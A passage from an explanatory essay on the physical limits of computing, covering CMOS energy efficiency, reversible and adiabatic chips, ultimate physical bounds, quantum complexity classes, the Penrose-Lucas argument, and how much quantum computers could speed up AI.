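Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 femtojoules, as much energy as 500 operations. The CMOS estimate counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. It is a fair guide for work that uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it, as training can. A model that fetches every parameter to produce one token could not achieve the 200-fold gain unless memory improved as well.

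*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* disputes Cannell's claim that the losses in today's wires are already close to as low as they will ever be. The claim is plausible for capacitance, which has hardly changed in 15 years, but lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut these losses by a factor of 12 with the same wires.

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate that conventional CMOS is only about ten times away from its limit, with a factor of two left on the industry's roadmap to 2037 and perhaps another four before thermal noise causes errors. Frank has worked on an alternative to conventional CMOS since the 1990s, so he has a reason to stress its limits. Their estimate is closer to that of Ho and colleagues than it looks, because it counts only gains in the basic circuits. By their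 own account, the efficiency of the leading American supercomputer rose about 40,000-fold between 1997 and 2022, with a factor of 200 from better devices and another 200 from better design of the whole machine. If devices have a factor of ten left, design would have to supply a factor of 20 to reach Ho's estimate, which would take about 14 years at the past rate. Nobody knows whether design can still improve that much, and the specialised circuits in AI chips have already achieved some of the possible gain.

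### How long a 200-fold gain would last

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers a broader set of chips, gives a doubling time of three years. At these rates, counting from 2023, improvement would run out between about 2038 and 2046. If the true limit is five times lower, improvement could run out by 2034, and if it is five times higher, improvement could last into the 2050s.

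NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, shows how much of the room for improvement chip designers have used since the H100. NVIDIA lists Rubin's speed in each number format. According to AgentWiki, the chip draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which is consistent with NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 chips for a 100-megawatt site. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it would do 4-bit work at its 8-bit speed.

| Number format | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Gain | Left before the CMOS limit |
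|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.2 to 1.6× | 130 to 170× |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² | 2.7 to 3.4× | 120 to 155× |
| 4-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 5 to 7× | 240 to 310× |

For 16-bit work, efficiency has risen by only 5% to 12% a year since 2022, far below the historical rate. The "200-fold" figure depends on using 16-bit operations, since the H100 was about 1,700 times below the limit when counted in 4-bit operations. On the central estimate, there is still room for a more than 100-fold improvement in either format. But most of the recent gain has come from using smaller formats, and there is little room to shrink them further. The remaining gains have to come from lower voltages, shorter wires and leaner circuits, and the 16-bit figures suggest that these are coming slowly.

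The remaining factor would still allow very large training runs. In 100 days, a data centre that supplied one gigawatt to chips at the central CMOS limit would do about 7.5 × 10²⁹ sixteen-bit operations if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. That is nearly four times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, and almost 200 times what all of Colossus 2 could do in the same period.

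### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing escapes the Landauer limit by avoiding most erasure. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how in 1973. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is blank again. Each step must be reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs.

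Bennett's method takes extra memory and time. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analysed the trade-off between them for a long calculation that a computer divides into equal stretches, saving checkpoints along the way. Room for one more checkpoint doubles the number of stretches the computer can complete without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of moves. With room for 11 checkpoints, it can complete 1,024 stretches, but needs up to 59,000 moves.

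Erasing only an occasional checkpoint usually takes less energy than erasing each one immediately. Suppose a reversible move uses one unit of energy, erasing a checkpoint uses eight, and there is room for four checkpoints. The best schedule then uses nine reversible moves and one erasure to advance four stretches. That takes 17 units, or 4.25 per stretch, compared with nine per stretch for erasing every old checkpoint immediately. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that repeating a block of steps like this is the best strategy for any long calculation, with the block's length depending on how much energy an erasure uses relative to a reversible move.

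Engineers can build reversible logic from ordinary transistors. A conventional chip connects each wire abruptly to the power supply, and the energy stored on the wire turns to heat when the wire discharges. In adiabatic circuits the voltage rises and falls gradually, and most of the energy flows back to the supply. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that such circuits also need reversible logic, because a circuit that erases a bit has no path for returning the charge and so loses the full switching energy. In present chips, that energy is tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit.

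The main drawback of adiabatic circuits is that they are slower. At half the speed, each operation loses about half as much energy, and since there are half as many operations per second, power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that a customer could then do the same work with half the electricity by using twice as many chips.

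That would lose money at today's prices. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A second chip would therefore cost about $30,000 and save $1,500. Slow, efficient chips will be worth buying only if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity, or if a data centre cannot get more power at any price.

Frank and Edwards calculated that adiabatic CMOS could eventually be up to 400 times as efficient as conventional CMOS. That figure is for chips limited to a hundredth of a watt each. The advantage shrinks at higher power, and an H100 draws 700 watts.

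Progress in building such chips has been slow. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a product. He blames the inductors, coils that store the recycled energy between cycles and waste too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors, which would suit small chips that already work at very low temperatures, but an AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers of these inductors.

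Vaire has come closest to a practical chip. In August 2025 it tested Ice River, which combines reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on one piece of silicon. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Ordinary AI chips have historically taken about a year to achieve a similar saving. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple, using only shift registers and adders, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance.

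Other reversible designs give up ordinary transistors. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost only 24 kT per junction. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes storing bits in the spins of single charge carriers. In its simulations, a logic gate uses about 125 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin. Including the energy for refrigeration, the gate would be about 100 times as efficient as the same gate in CMOS at its practical minimum energy, and an optimistic design could reach 30,000 times. But the gate takes 172 nanoseconds, about 300 clock cycles of an H100, and nobody has built a processor from such gates. Extropic and MIT have proposed a different kind of machine that uses thermal noise as part of the calculation. IO+'s *New computer architecture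 aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that the machine could make some AI tasks 10,000 times as efficient, but it also exists only in simulation.

Reversible computing can in theory avoid the Landauer limit, so the forum post that used the limit to argue against the singularity was wrong to treat it as final. The post was right that reversible machines are impractical today. Half a century after Bennett's proof, the best demonstration in silicon saves less than a third of the energy on simple circuits.

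### Stacking and light

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the next technology on his curve. Stacking circuits lets signals travel micrometres instead of millimetres. Memory makers already sell stacked chips. The obstacle is heat, because ten layers of logic produce about ten times as much heat as one, and all of that heat has to escape through the same surface.

Frank and Edwards calculated that using all the extra density in the industry's roadmap to 2037 would raise the power of a 700-watt chip to about 5,600 watts. To stay at 700 watts, the chip would have to run its clock seven times slower, and it would do only about twice as much work as today's. Cooling can improve, and the AI company Cerebras already sells a single giant chip that draws up to 23 kilowatts. But while stacking fits more computing into a given space, it increases the computing done per joule only by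 saving energy on wires.

Optical links save energy over long distances. A light signal uses energy when it is converted from electricity and back, but very little in between, while an electrical signal has to charge the whole length of its wire. NVIDIA now sells a network switch with the optical parts mounted beside the chip. According to Hashrate Index, it is five times as power-efficient as the previous generation. This reduces the energy needed to connect thousands of chips, but optical links don't help with the very short wires between transistors, where conversion would use more energy than it saved.

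### The outermost bounds

Some limits would hold for any machine, whatever its technology. In 1962 Hans Bremermann used the speed of light and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, to derive a maximum processing speed of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 10⁴² bits.

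Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, combined such limits in 2000 to describe an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It would convert all its mass to energy and use all that energy to compute, which would make it a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives Lloyd's result as 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits, which is about 36 orders of magnitude faster than an H100. These bounds limit the speed of a machine that contains a given amount of energy. Unlike the Landauer limit, they don't set a minimum for how much energy it must use up.

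No future hardware will overcome such limits, as *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, notes, but they are too far away to matter this century. Google DeepMind's safety paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites two estimates of how long Moore's law could last. Lloyd calculated that, with a doubling every 18 months, it could not continue beyond 2250. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman gave it at most 600 years, based on all the computing that a civilisation could ever do in an expanding universe. DeepMind concludes that physical limits should have no meaningful effect on when AI matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

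The conclusion is sound for the near future, but the paper considers only the most distant limits. CMOS has at most decades left. Even if its limit is five times lower than Ho and colleagues estimate, chips improving at the fastest recent rate would not reach it before about 2034, after the end of the decade that DeepMind uses to define short timelines. A forecast that puts AGI in the 2040s is more vulnerable to hardware limits, because ordinary chips may have stopped becoming more efficient by then. More computing would then require either proportionally more electricity or a technology that nobody has yet made work at scale.

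## Can a quantum computer do anything that no ordinary computer can?

An ordinary computer with enough time and memory could find every answer that a quantum computer can, though some writers expect quantum computers to solve problems that ordinary ones never could. A quantum computer does work enormously faster at certain tasks.

### A search with two qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two basic states, such as two energy levels of an atom, and it can also be in a combination of them, called a superposition. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1 and ends the superposition. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, which probabilities can't, and so they can cancel each other out. (In general they are complex numbers, but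 ordinary ones are enough here.)

Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose that one of these is the code to a lock, and that a circuit can test codes. Lov Grover's search algorithm of 1996 finds the right code, here 10, in three steps:

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare an equal superposition | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Run the test, which reverses the sign of the right code | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
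| Replace each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average after the second step is ¼, so the third step gives ½ − ½ = 0 for a wrong code and ½ + ½ = 1 for the right one. A measurement then gives the right code, 10, with certainty after a single run of the test, whereas an ordinary computer might need three runs.

The third step singles out the right answer through interference, as the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel and that of the right answer builds up. Popular accounts often say instead that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. The second step does this in a sense, but measuring at that point would give a random code, because the square of −½ is ¼, the same as for the others. The designer of an algorithm has to arrange the cancellation without knowing the answer, and for most problems nobody knows how.

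### Many amplitudes, few readable bits

After the second step the two qubits are entangled, so giving each qubit its own pair of amplitudes can't reproduce the four numbers. Because of entanglement, describing n qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers instead of 2n. For 300 qubits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Almost none of this can be read out. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that n qubits can deliver at most n bits of information. Measuring 300 qubits gives 300 zeros and ones and destroys the amplitudes. Some proposals for hypercomputation (computing what no Turing machine could) assume that one qubit holds unlimited information because an amplitude can have infinitely many decimal places. Grabowska and Gunia rightly use Holevo's theorem to rebut them.

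However, Holevo's theorem limits only the information that can be read out of qubits, and their hidden amplitudes can still be useful before measurement. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, describe a case in which one person holds a list of 2ⁿ numbers and another must find out which of two categories it belongs to. (Mathematically, the list is a vector that lies either in a given subspace or at right angles to it.) The first person would have to send about 2^(n/2) ordinary bits, but only about n qubits. For n = 100, this means roughly 10¹⁵ bits or about 100 qubits. The answer is a single bit, which is within the limit set by Holevo's theorem.

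### Simulating a quantum computer

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by keeping a list of all its amplitudes. Each basic operation acts on one or two qubits and turns every amplitude into a weighted sum of at most four old ones. The simulator works through the operations in order, squares the final amplitudes to get probabilities and uses a random number to pick a result. Rounding the amplitudes introduces errors, but these grow only in proportion to the number of operations, so a few extra digits keep them harmless.

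Simulating a quantum computer by storing a list of all its amplitudes takes a lot of memory. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which at eight bytes each would fill the memory of about 31,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Each additional qubit doubles that. A simulator can avoid storing the list by adding up the contributions to one result at a time. This needs little memory, but the time it takes grows exponentially.

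No quantum computer of any size can perform hypercomputation, because an ordinary computer can simulate it, however slowly. If a quantum computer could tell whether any given program will eventually stop, an ordinary computer could do so too by simulating the quantum computer, which would contradict Turing's proof.

Proposals that avoid this conclusion must go beyond the standard machine. In 2002 the physicist Tien Kieu suggested using a quantum system to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, another problem that no Turing machine can solve. His system has infinitely many energy levels, and nobody knows how to calculate in advance how long it must run. Grabowska and Gunia list other schemes that depend on time travel, infinitely many steps in a finite time or measurements of infinite precision. They follow the logician Martin Davis, who objected that such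 schemes reach an impossible result by assuming something infinite from the start.

### P, NP and BQP

If quantum computers can't solve any problem that ordinary computers can't, their value depends on which problems they solve quickly. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check that quickly, even if finding the proof is hard. BQP contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve that quickly with a small chance of error.

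Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates NP with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003, and anyone could confirm its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer and was completed in May 2004. Deciding whether a round trip exists within a given length is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

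Much of what people believe about these classes is still unproved:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Every problem in P is also in NP and in BQP | Proved |
| An ordinary computer can solve every problem in BQP, given enough time | Proved |
| Some problems in NP are outside P | Conjectured |
| Some problems in BQP are outside P | Conjectured |
| Some problems in NP, including all NP-complete ones, are outside BQP | Conjectured |
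| Some problems in BQP are outside NP | Conjectured |

Factoring is the best evidence that quantum computers are faster at something important. Peter Shor found an efficient quantum method in 1994. Huang and colleagues note that decades of research have produced no efficient method for ordinary computers, despite the money at stake in codes that depend on factoring. In November 2026, Google published a factoring algorithm for ordinary computers from its AI system Cogentic. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the accompanying proof, if correct, guarantees a shorter factoring time than the previous best guarantee, which dated from 1992. But the best practical methods already seemed to run at about that speed, which is still far from efficient.

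For NP-complete problems the prospects are much worse. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps, and Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do better if it can only test candidates. A quantum computer could check the 10³⁰ selections from 100 items in about 10¹⁵ steps, but with 200 items it would need 10³⁰. The limit for NP-complete problems remains a conjecture because an algorithm might exploit some feature of the problem instead of testing blindly. Grabowska and Gunia attribute the poor prospects to Holevo's theorem instead, but the theorem allows a yes-or-no answer, which is only one bit.

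A recent theorem shows how much quantum speedups depend on such features. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured it in 2009, and David Turturean proved it with the help of an unreleased Anthropic model in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). It concerns algorithms that learn about their input only by looking up bits of it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues explain how it limits quantum speedups in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after t lookups, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2t in the input bits. Unless that polynomial is nearly constant, the theorem guarantees that at least one bit substantially influences it. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, fix its value and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies, which reveals the answer. On most inputs, the number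 of lookups this takes is at most a fixed power of t.

For questions of this kind, an exponential quantum speedup is possible only on rare inputs with a special structure. Shor's algorithm, for example, works on a sequence of numbers that repeats at regular intervals. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the theorem doesn't affect factoring or the simulation of physics and chemistry. He was replying to a computer scientist who had announced after the proof came out that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem for which quantum computers need exponentially fewer lookups than ordinary computers, even on random data.

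The list of useful structures is still growing. Anthropic's AI has found a nearly efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems used in cryptography, though Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, calls it impractical as it stands.

There are also signs that BQP includes problems outside NP. Ran Raz and Avishay Tal used a problem devised by Aaronson to prove that, when algorithms can access their data only by looking up individual entries, quantum computers can quickly solve some problems outside a much larger class that contains NP. Some answers from a quantum computer may therefore have no short proof that an ordinary computer could check.

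The classification matters less if P equals NP, and 2026 brought evidence both for and against that. In October OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms for ordinary computers to solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about whether a list of conditions can all be true together. The algorithms refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard 3-SAT is. In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that such calculations may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the proof doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before these results, 95% after the first and 96% after the second.

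### From "no hypercomputation" to "no contribution"

Grabowska and Gunia's main argument against quantum computers as a route to superintelligence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. From the beginning, people have tied the creation of superintelligence to growth in computing power.
2. The computing power of ordinary machines has limits.
3. Some researchers have tried to show that quantum computers can surpass these limits, and so might make superintelligence easier to create.
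4. Physics sets hard limits for every computing machine, quantum computers included, which rule out hypercomputation.
5. Therefore quantum computers cannot contribute to the creation of superintelligence.

The fourth premise is right about hypercomputation, and the paper usefully corrects writers who treat a quantum computer as able to solve anything. Grabowska and Gunia are also right that exponential speedups exist only for special problems.

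But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument uses "computing power" in two senses. The first premise uses it to mean how much computing a machine can do in a given time, and the fourth uses it to mean which problems a machine can solve at all. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second, but with unlimited memory and time it could have solved every problem that a GB300 can. Neither machine can hypercompute, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that GPUs could not have contributed anything to AI.

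The argument would work if superintelligence required hypercomputation, but Grabowska and Gunia give no reason to think it does. They concede that researchers who discuss superintelligence rarely mention hypercomputation, but still call it central to the debate. As Yampolskiy argues in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

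Grabowska and Gunia also describe a second barrier, the hard problems in NP, and write that a singularity through quantum computing seems to require crossing both. The Swedish route is a good reason to doubt this. By June 2003, less than three months after Helsgaun found it, researchers had proved that no other route could be even 0.01% shorter. Someone planning deliveries could have used it then, without waiting another eleven months for proof that it was the shortest. An AI could far outperform people by quickly finding very good answers to such problems, even if it had no fast method for always finding the best one.

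Several errors in Grabowska and Gunia's paper make its conclusion look stronger than it is. The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the point at which a quantum computer does something that ordinary computers can't do in practice. The paper treats it as crossing the Turing barrier and concludes that it doesn't appear feasible. Google announced in 2019 that it had achieved quantum supremacy in the usual sense. In 2024 its Willow chip took under five minutes for a sampling task that, by Google's estimate, would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. The task has no practical use, and an ordinary computer could still do it in principle.

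The paper also describes factoring as impossible in finite time on any machine before Shor's algorithm. Trying every divisor factors any number in finite time, and in 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Grabowska and Gunia correctly write that nobody knows how BQP relates to NP, but they later write that the two don't overlap and that quantum computers certainly can't solve the hardest NP problems. The classes do overlap, since both contain all of P. Both also contain the yes-or-no version of factoring, which asks whether a number has a factor below a given size. The claim about the hardest NP problems is a conjecture.

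Most of the writers they answer didn't need hypercomputation either. By their account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998 linked superintelligence to growth in computing power from quantum technology, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected the singularity to involve many technologies, including quantum computing. A proof about unsolvable problems can't refute these claims, because they are about speed and usefulness. Their objection applies better to Yampolskiy, who wrote that quantum computing, and perhaps some form of hypercomputation, would avoid most of the limits that computational complexity sets. For NP-complete problems, all the evidence so far is against him. Whether quantum computers could help AI by making it faster depends on which of its calculations they speed up and by how much.

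### Gödel and the mathematician

Some people hold the opposite view, that ordinary computers will never match the mind because the mind depends on quantum physics. The best-known argument for this starts from a result in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. He showed how to take any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that includes basic arithmetic, call it F, and construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F could prove G, F would contradict itself. So F can't prove G, which means G is true.

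The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961. Suppose a program produces all of a mathematician's reasoning. Then everything the mathematician can prove follows from some system F. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, even though F can't prove it. So F doesn't capture all of the mathematician's reasoning, and since the same holds for every F, no program can produce all of it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument at length from 1989 onwards.

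The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had made in 1960, is that Gödel's argument proves only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F describes all of someone's mathematical reasoning, it is immensely complicated, and people are poor judges of consistency even in simple systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

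Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that the argument should apply to what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful reflection. In a second version of the argument, from 1994, the mathematician supposes "I am F" and reasons from there. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this version assumes people can know their own reasoning to be sound, and that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a program. I think this reply succeeds. An AI also doesn't have to be a consistent system, and Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

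Computers have since become very good at proving theorems, the activity that Lucas and Penrose chose as their example. AI systems running on ordinary chips produced the proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and of VP ≠ VNP. So even if Penrose's argument is correct, ordinary computers can still do mathematics that people had failed to do for decades. These proofs don't refute his argument, because it concerns conscious understanding and everything that people could ever prove.

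### Quantum effects in the brain

If the mind does something that no program can, some physical process in the brain must make it possible. Penrose looked for one in the collapse of superpositions. In standard quantum mechanics, measuring a superposition collapses it, with a random result. Penrose proposed that a superposition of two arrangements of matter also collapses without measurement, after a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is a gravitational energy that measures how different the two arrangements are. He suggested that the outcome of this collapse might be neither random nor computable.

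The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that give cells their shape. In the theory he and Penrose published in 1996, superpositions build up across the proteins of many microtubules, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. For a moment lasting 25 milliseconds, E is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, which they estimated would require about 20 billion protein molecules.

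Such a superposition would have to survive for the full 25 milliseconds. Heat and passing molecules disturb superpositions, a process called decoherence, so builders of quantum computers carefully isolate their qubits. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, hundreds of billions of times too short.

Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, with charges much further apart than in theirs. They calculated that a superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They reached the required 10 to 100 milliseconds only by assuming that ordered water around the microtubules shields them. Nobody has measured a superposition lasting nearly that long in a living cell.

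Recent experiments have made it more plausible that microtubules matter to consciousness, but have provided little support for the quantum part of the theory. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. That result fits the theory, but it would also fit any other account in which anaesthetics act on microtubules. The same year, another group reported that molecules in microtubules can emit ultraviolet light collectively, which is a true quantum effect at room temperature. The effect is far briefer than the theory requires, and nobody has connected it to thought.

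A test of the collapse itself gave evidence against the simplest version of the idea. That version predicts that all matter gives off faint radiation, and in 2020 physicists reported that a detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain had picked up less than predicted. Penrose's own version doesn't predict the radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out.

Grabowska and Gunia cite a different kind of evidence, a 2020 study in which a quantum model of learning simulated human decisions better than a classical one. They rightly add that this doesn't make the brain a quantum device, since classical processes can produce quantum-like statistics. They also repeat Aaronson's argument that people are bad at tasks such as factoring, at which quantum computers excel. This is evidence against the brain being a general-purpose quantum computer, but it is weaker against Penrose, who never claimed that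 the brain runs Shor's factoring algorithm.

Penrose's theory therefore gives no reason to think quantum computers would succeed where ordinary ones fail. A quantum computer follows standard quantum mechanics, which an ordinary computer can simulate, and its measurement results are random. Penrose's theory requires a collapse that no computer can simulate, governed by a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet found. If he is right, even a quantum computer with a million perfect qubits would lack this kind of collapse, as a GPU does, and engineers would have to build a third kind of machine that uses the new physics.

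A quantum computer would have an advantage in imitating the brain only if thought depended on long-lived, computable quantum effects. An ordinary computer could still simulate such a brain, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

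## How much faster could quantum computers make AI?

Quantum computers are expected to be enormously faster than ordinary computers at a few kinds of calculation, moderately faster at many more, and no faster at most of the rest. How much they could speed up AI depends on which kinds of calculation AI needs.

In an exponential speedup, the quantum computer's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, while the best known ordinary method's work grows exponentially or nearly so. The standard example is factoring, which Shor's algorithm turns into a search for the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep only the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order, so the pattern's length is four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor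 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of a huge number of powers, and interference cancels nearly every result except those from which the pattern's length can be calculated.

Simulating molecules and materials is the other main example. Interacting particles have amplitudes just as qubits do, so simulating them on an ordinary computer involves the same exponential growth as simulating a quantum computer. A quantum computer can represent each two-state particle with one qubit.

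AI does neither of these things. Training and running a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and nobody has found a hidden pattern in that work that Shor's method could exploit. Researchers have therefore looked to quantum methods for searching, which usually give a quadratic speedup, and for algebra on large tables, which might give an exponential one.

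### When Grover search breaks even

Grover's algorithm searches N candidates in about √N steps, but each step is slow. Suppose an ordinary cluster checks 10¹⁵ candidates a second and a quantum computer performs 10³ steps a second. The cluster needs N/10¹⁵ seconds and the quantum computer √N/10³. These times are equal when N is 10²⁴, and each machine then takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The quantum computer is faster only for larger searches. A tenfold speedup requires 10²⁶ candidates, which the quantum computer would take more than 300 years to search.

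The break-even time is the ordinary machine's rate divided by the square of the quantum machine's rate. Making the quantum computer ten times faster would cut the 32 years to about four months, and making it a hundred times faster would cut them to 28 hours. Adding more quantum computers helps much less. If 100 of them split the candidates, each searches a hundredth as many, which takes a tenth of the steps. The group is therefore only ten times faster than one machine, whereas 100 ordinary clusters are 100 times faster than one.

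Larger speedups change the result completely:

| Quantum steps for N candidates | Break-even number of candidates | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| N^(1/2) (quadratic) | 10²⁴ | 32 years |
| N^(1/3) (cubic) | 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes |
| N^(1/4) (quartic) | 10¹⁶ | 10 seconds |

Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google reached the same view in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). Even with assumptions that favoured the quantum computer, they found that quadratic speedups had poor prospects and quartic speedups had much better ones. They added that specialists already regarded this as folk wisdom, but people working on applications often didn't know it.

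Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared a single NVIDIA A100, a GPU from 2020, with a hypothetical quantum computer far better than any that existed. It had 10,000 logical qubits, which are reliable qubits each made from many error-prone physical ones. The GPU does about 2 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations a second and the quantum computer about 10⁴, so the GPU is more than ten billion times as fast. Hoefler and colleagues wanted a quantum search to break even with the GPU within about two weeks. By the formula above, a search would need 23 days to break even if testing a candidate took just one such operation, and any useful test takes many more operations.

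Including price makes the comparison worse for quantum computers. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) assumes that superconducting quantum gates are 10³ times slower than a GPU's operations, that error correction adds another factor of 10², and that a dollar buys 10⁸ times as much parallel work on GPUs. These factors multiply to a disadvantage of 10¹³, which a quadratic speedup overcomes only for problems with more than 10²⁶ candidates.

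AI developers could in principle use Grover's method to search through a model's suggestions. If a language model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, an ordinary computer needs about a million attempts and a quantum computer about a thousand steps. But each step has to run the whole model inside the quantum computer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which would take Hoefler's machine about 230 days and an A100 at full speed about a thousandth of a second.

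Searching through all possible parameter settings is hopeless, even for a quantum computer. If each of the 100 billion parameters has four bits, there are 2 to the power of 400 billion possible models. A quantum search would take roughly the square root of that many steps, which is still a number with 60 billion digits. Ordinary training avoids this search by calculating which way to adjust each parameter.

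Some optimisation problems may allow more than a quadratic speedup. In 2025, Google researchers published a quantum method, decoded quantum interferometry, that finds better approximate answers to certain curve-fitting problems than any known efficient method for ordinary computers. The method relies on algebraic structure in those problems, and nobody has found similar structure in neural network training.

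### Getting data in and answers out

In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, which appear throughout science and machine learning. Under suitable conditions, its number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. The amplitudes of 30 qubits can encode a billion unknowns. According to Huang and colleagues, the algorithm inspired hundreds of others for machine learning and optimisation, many with claims of exponential speedups.

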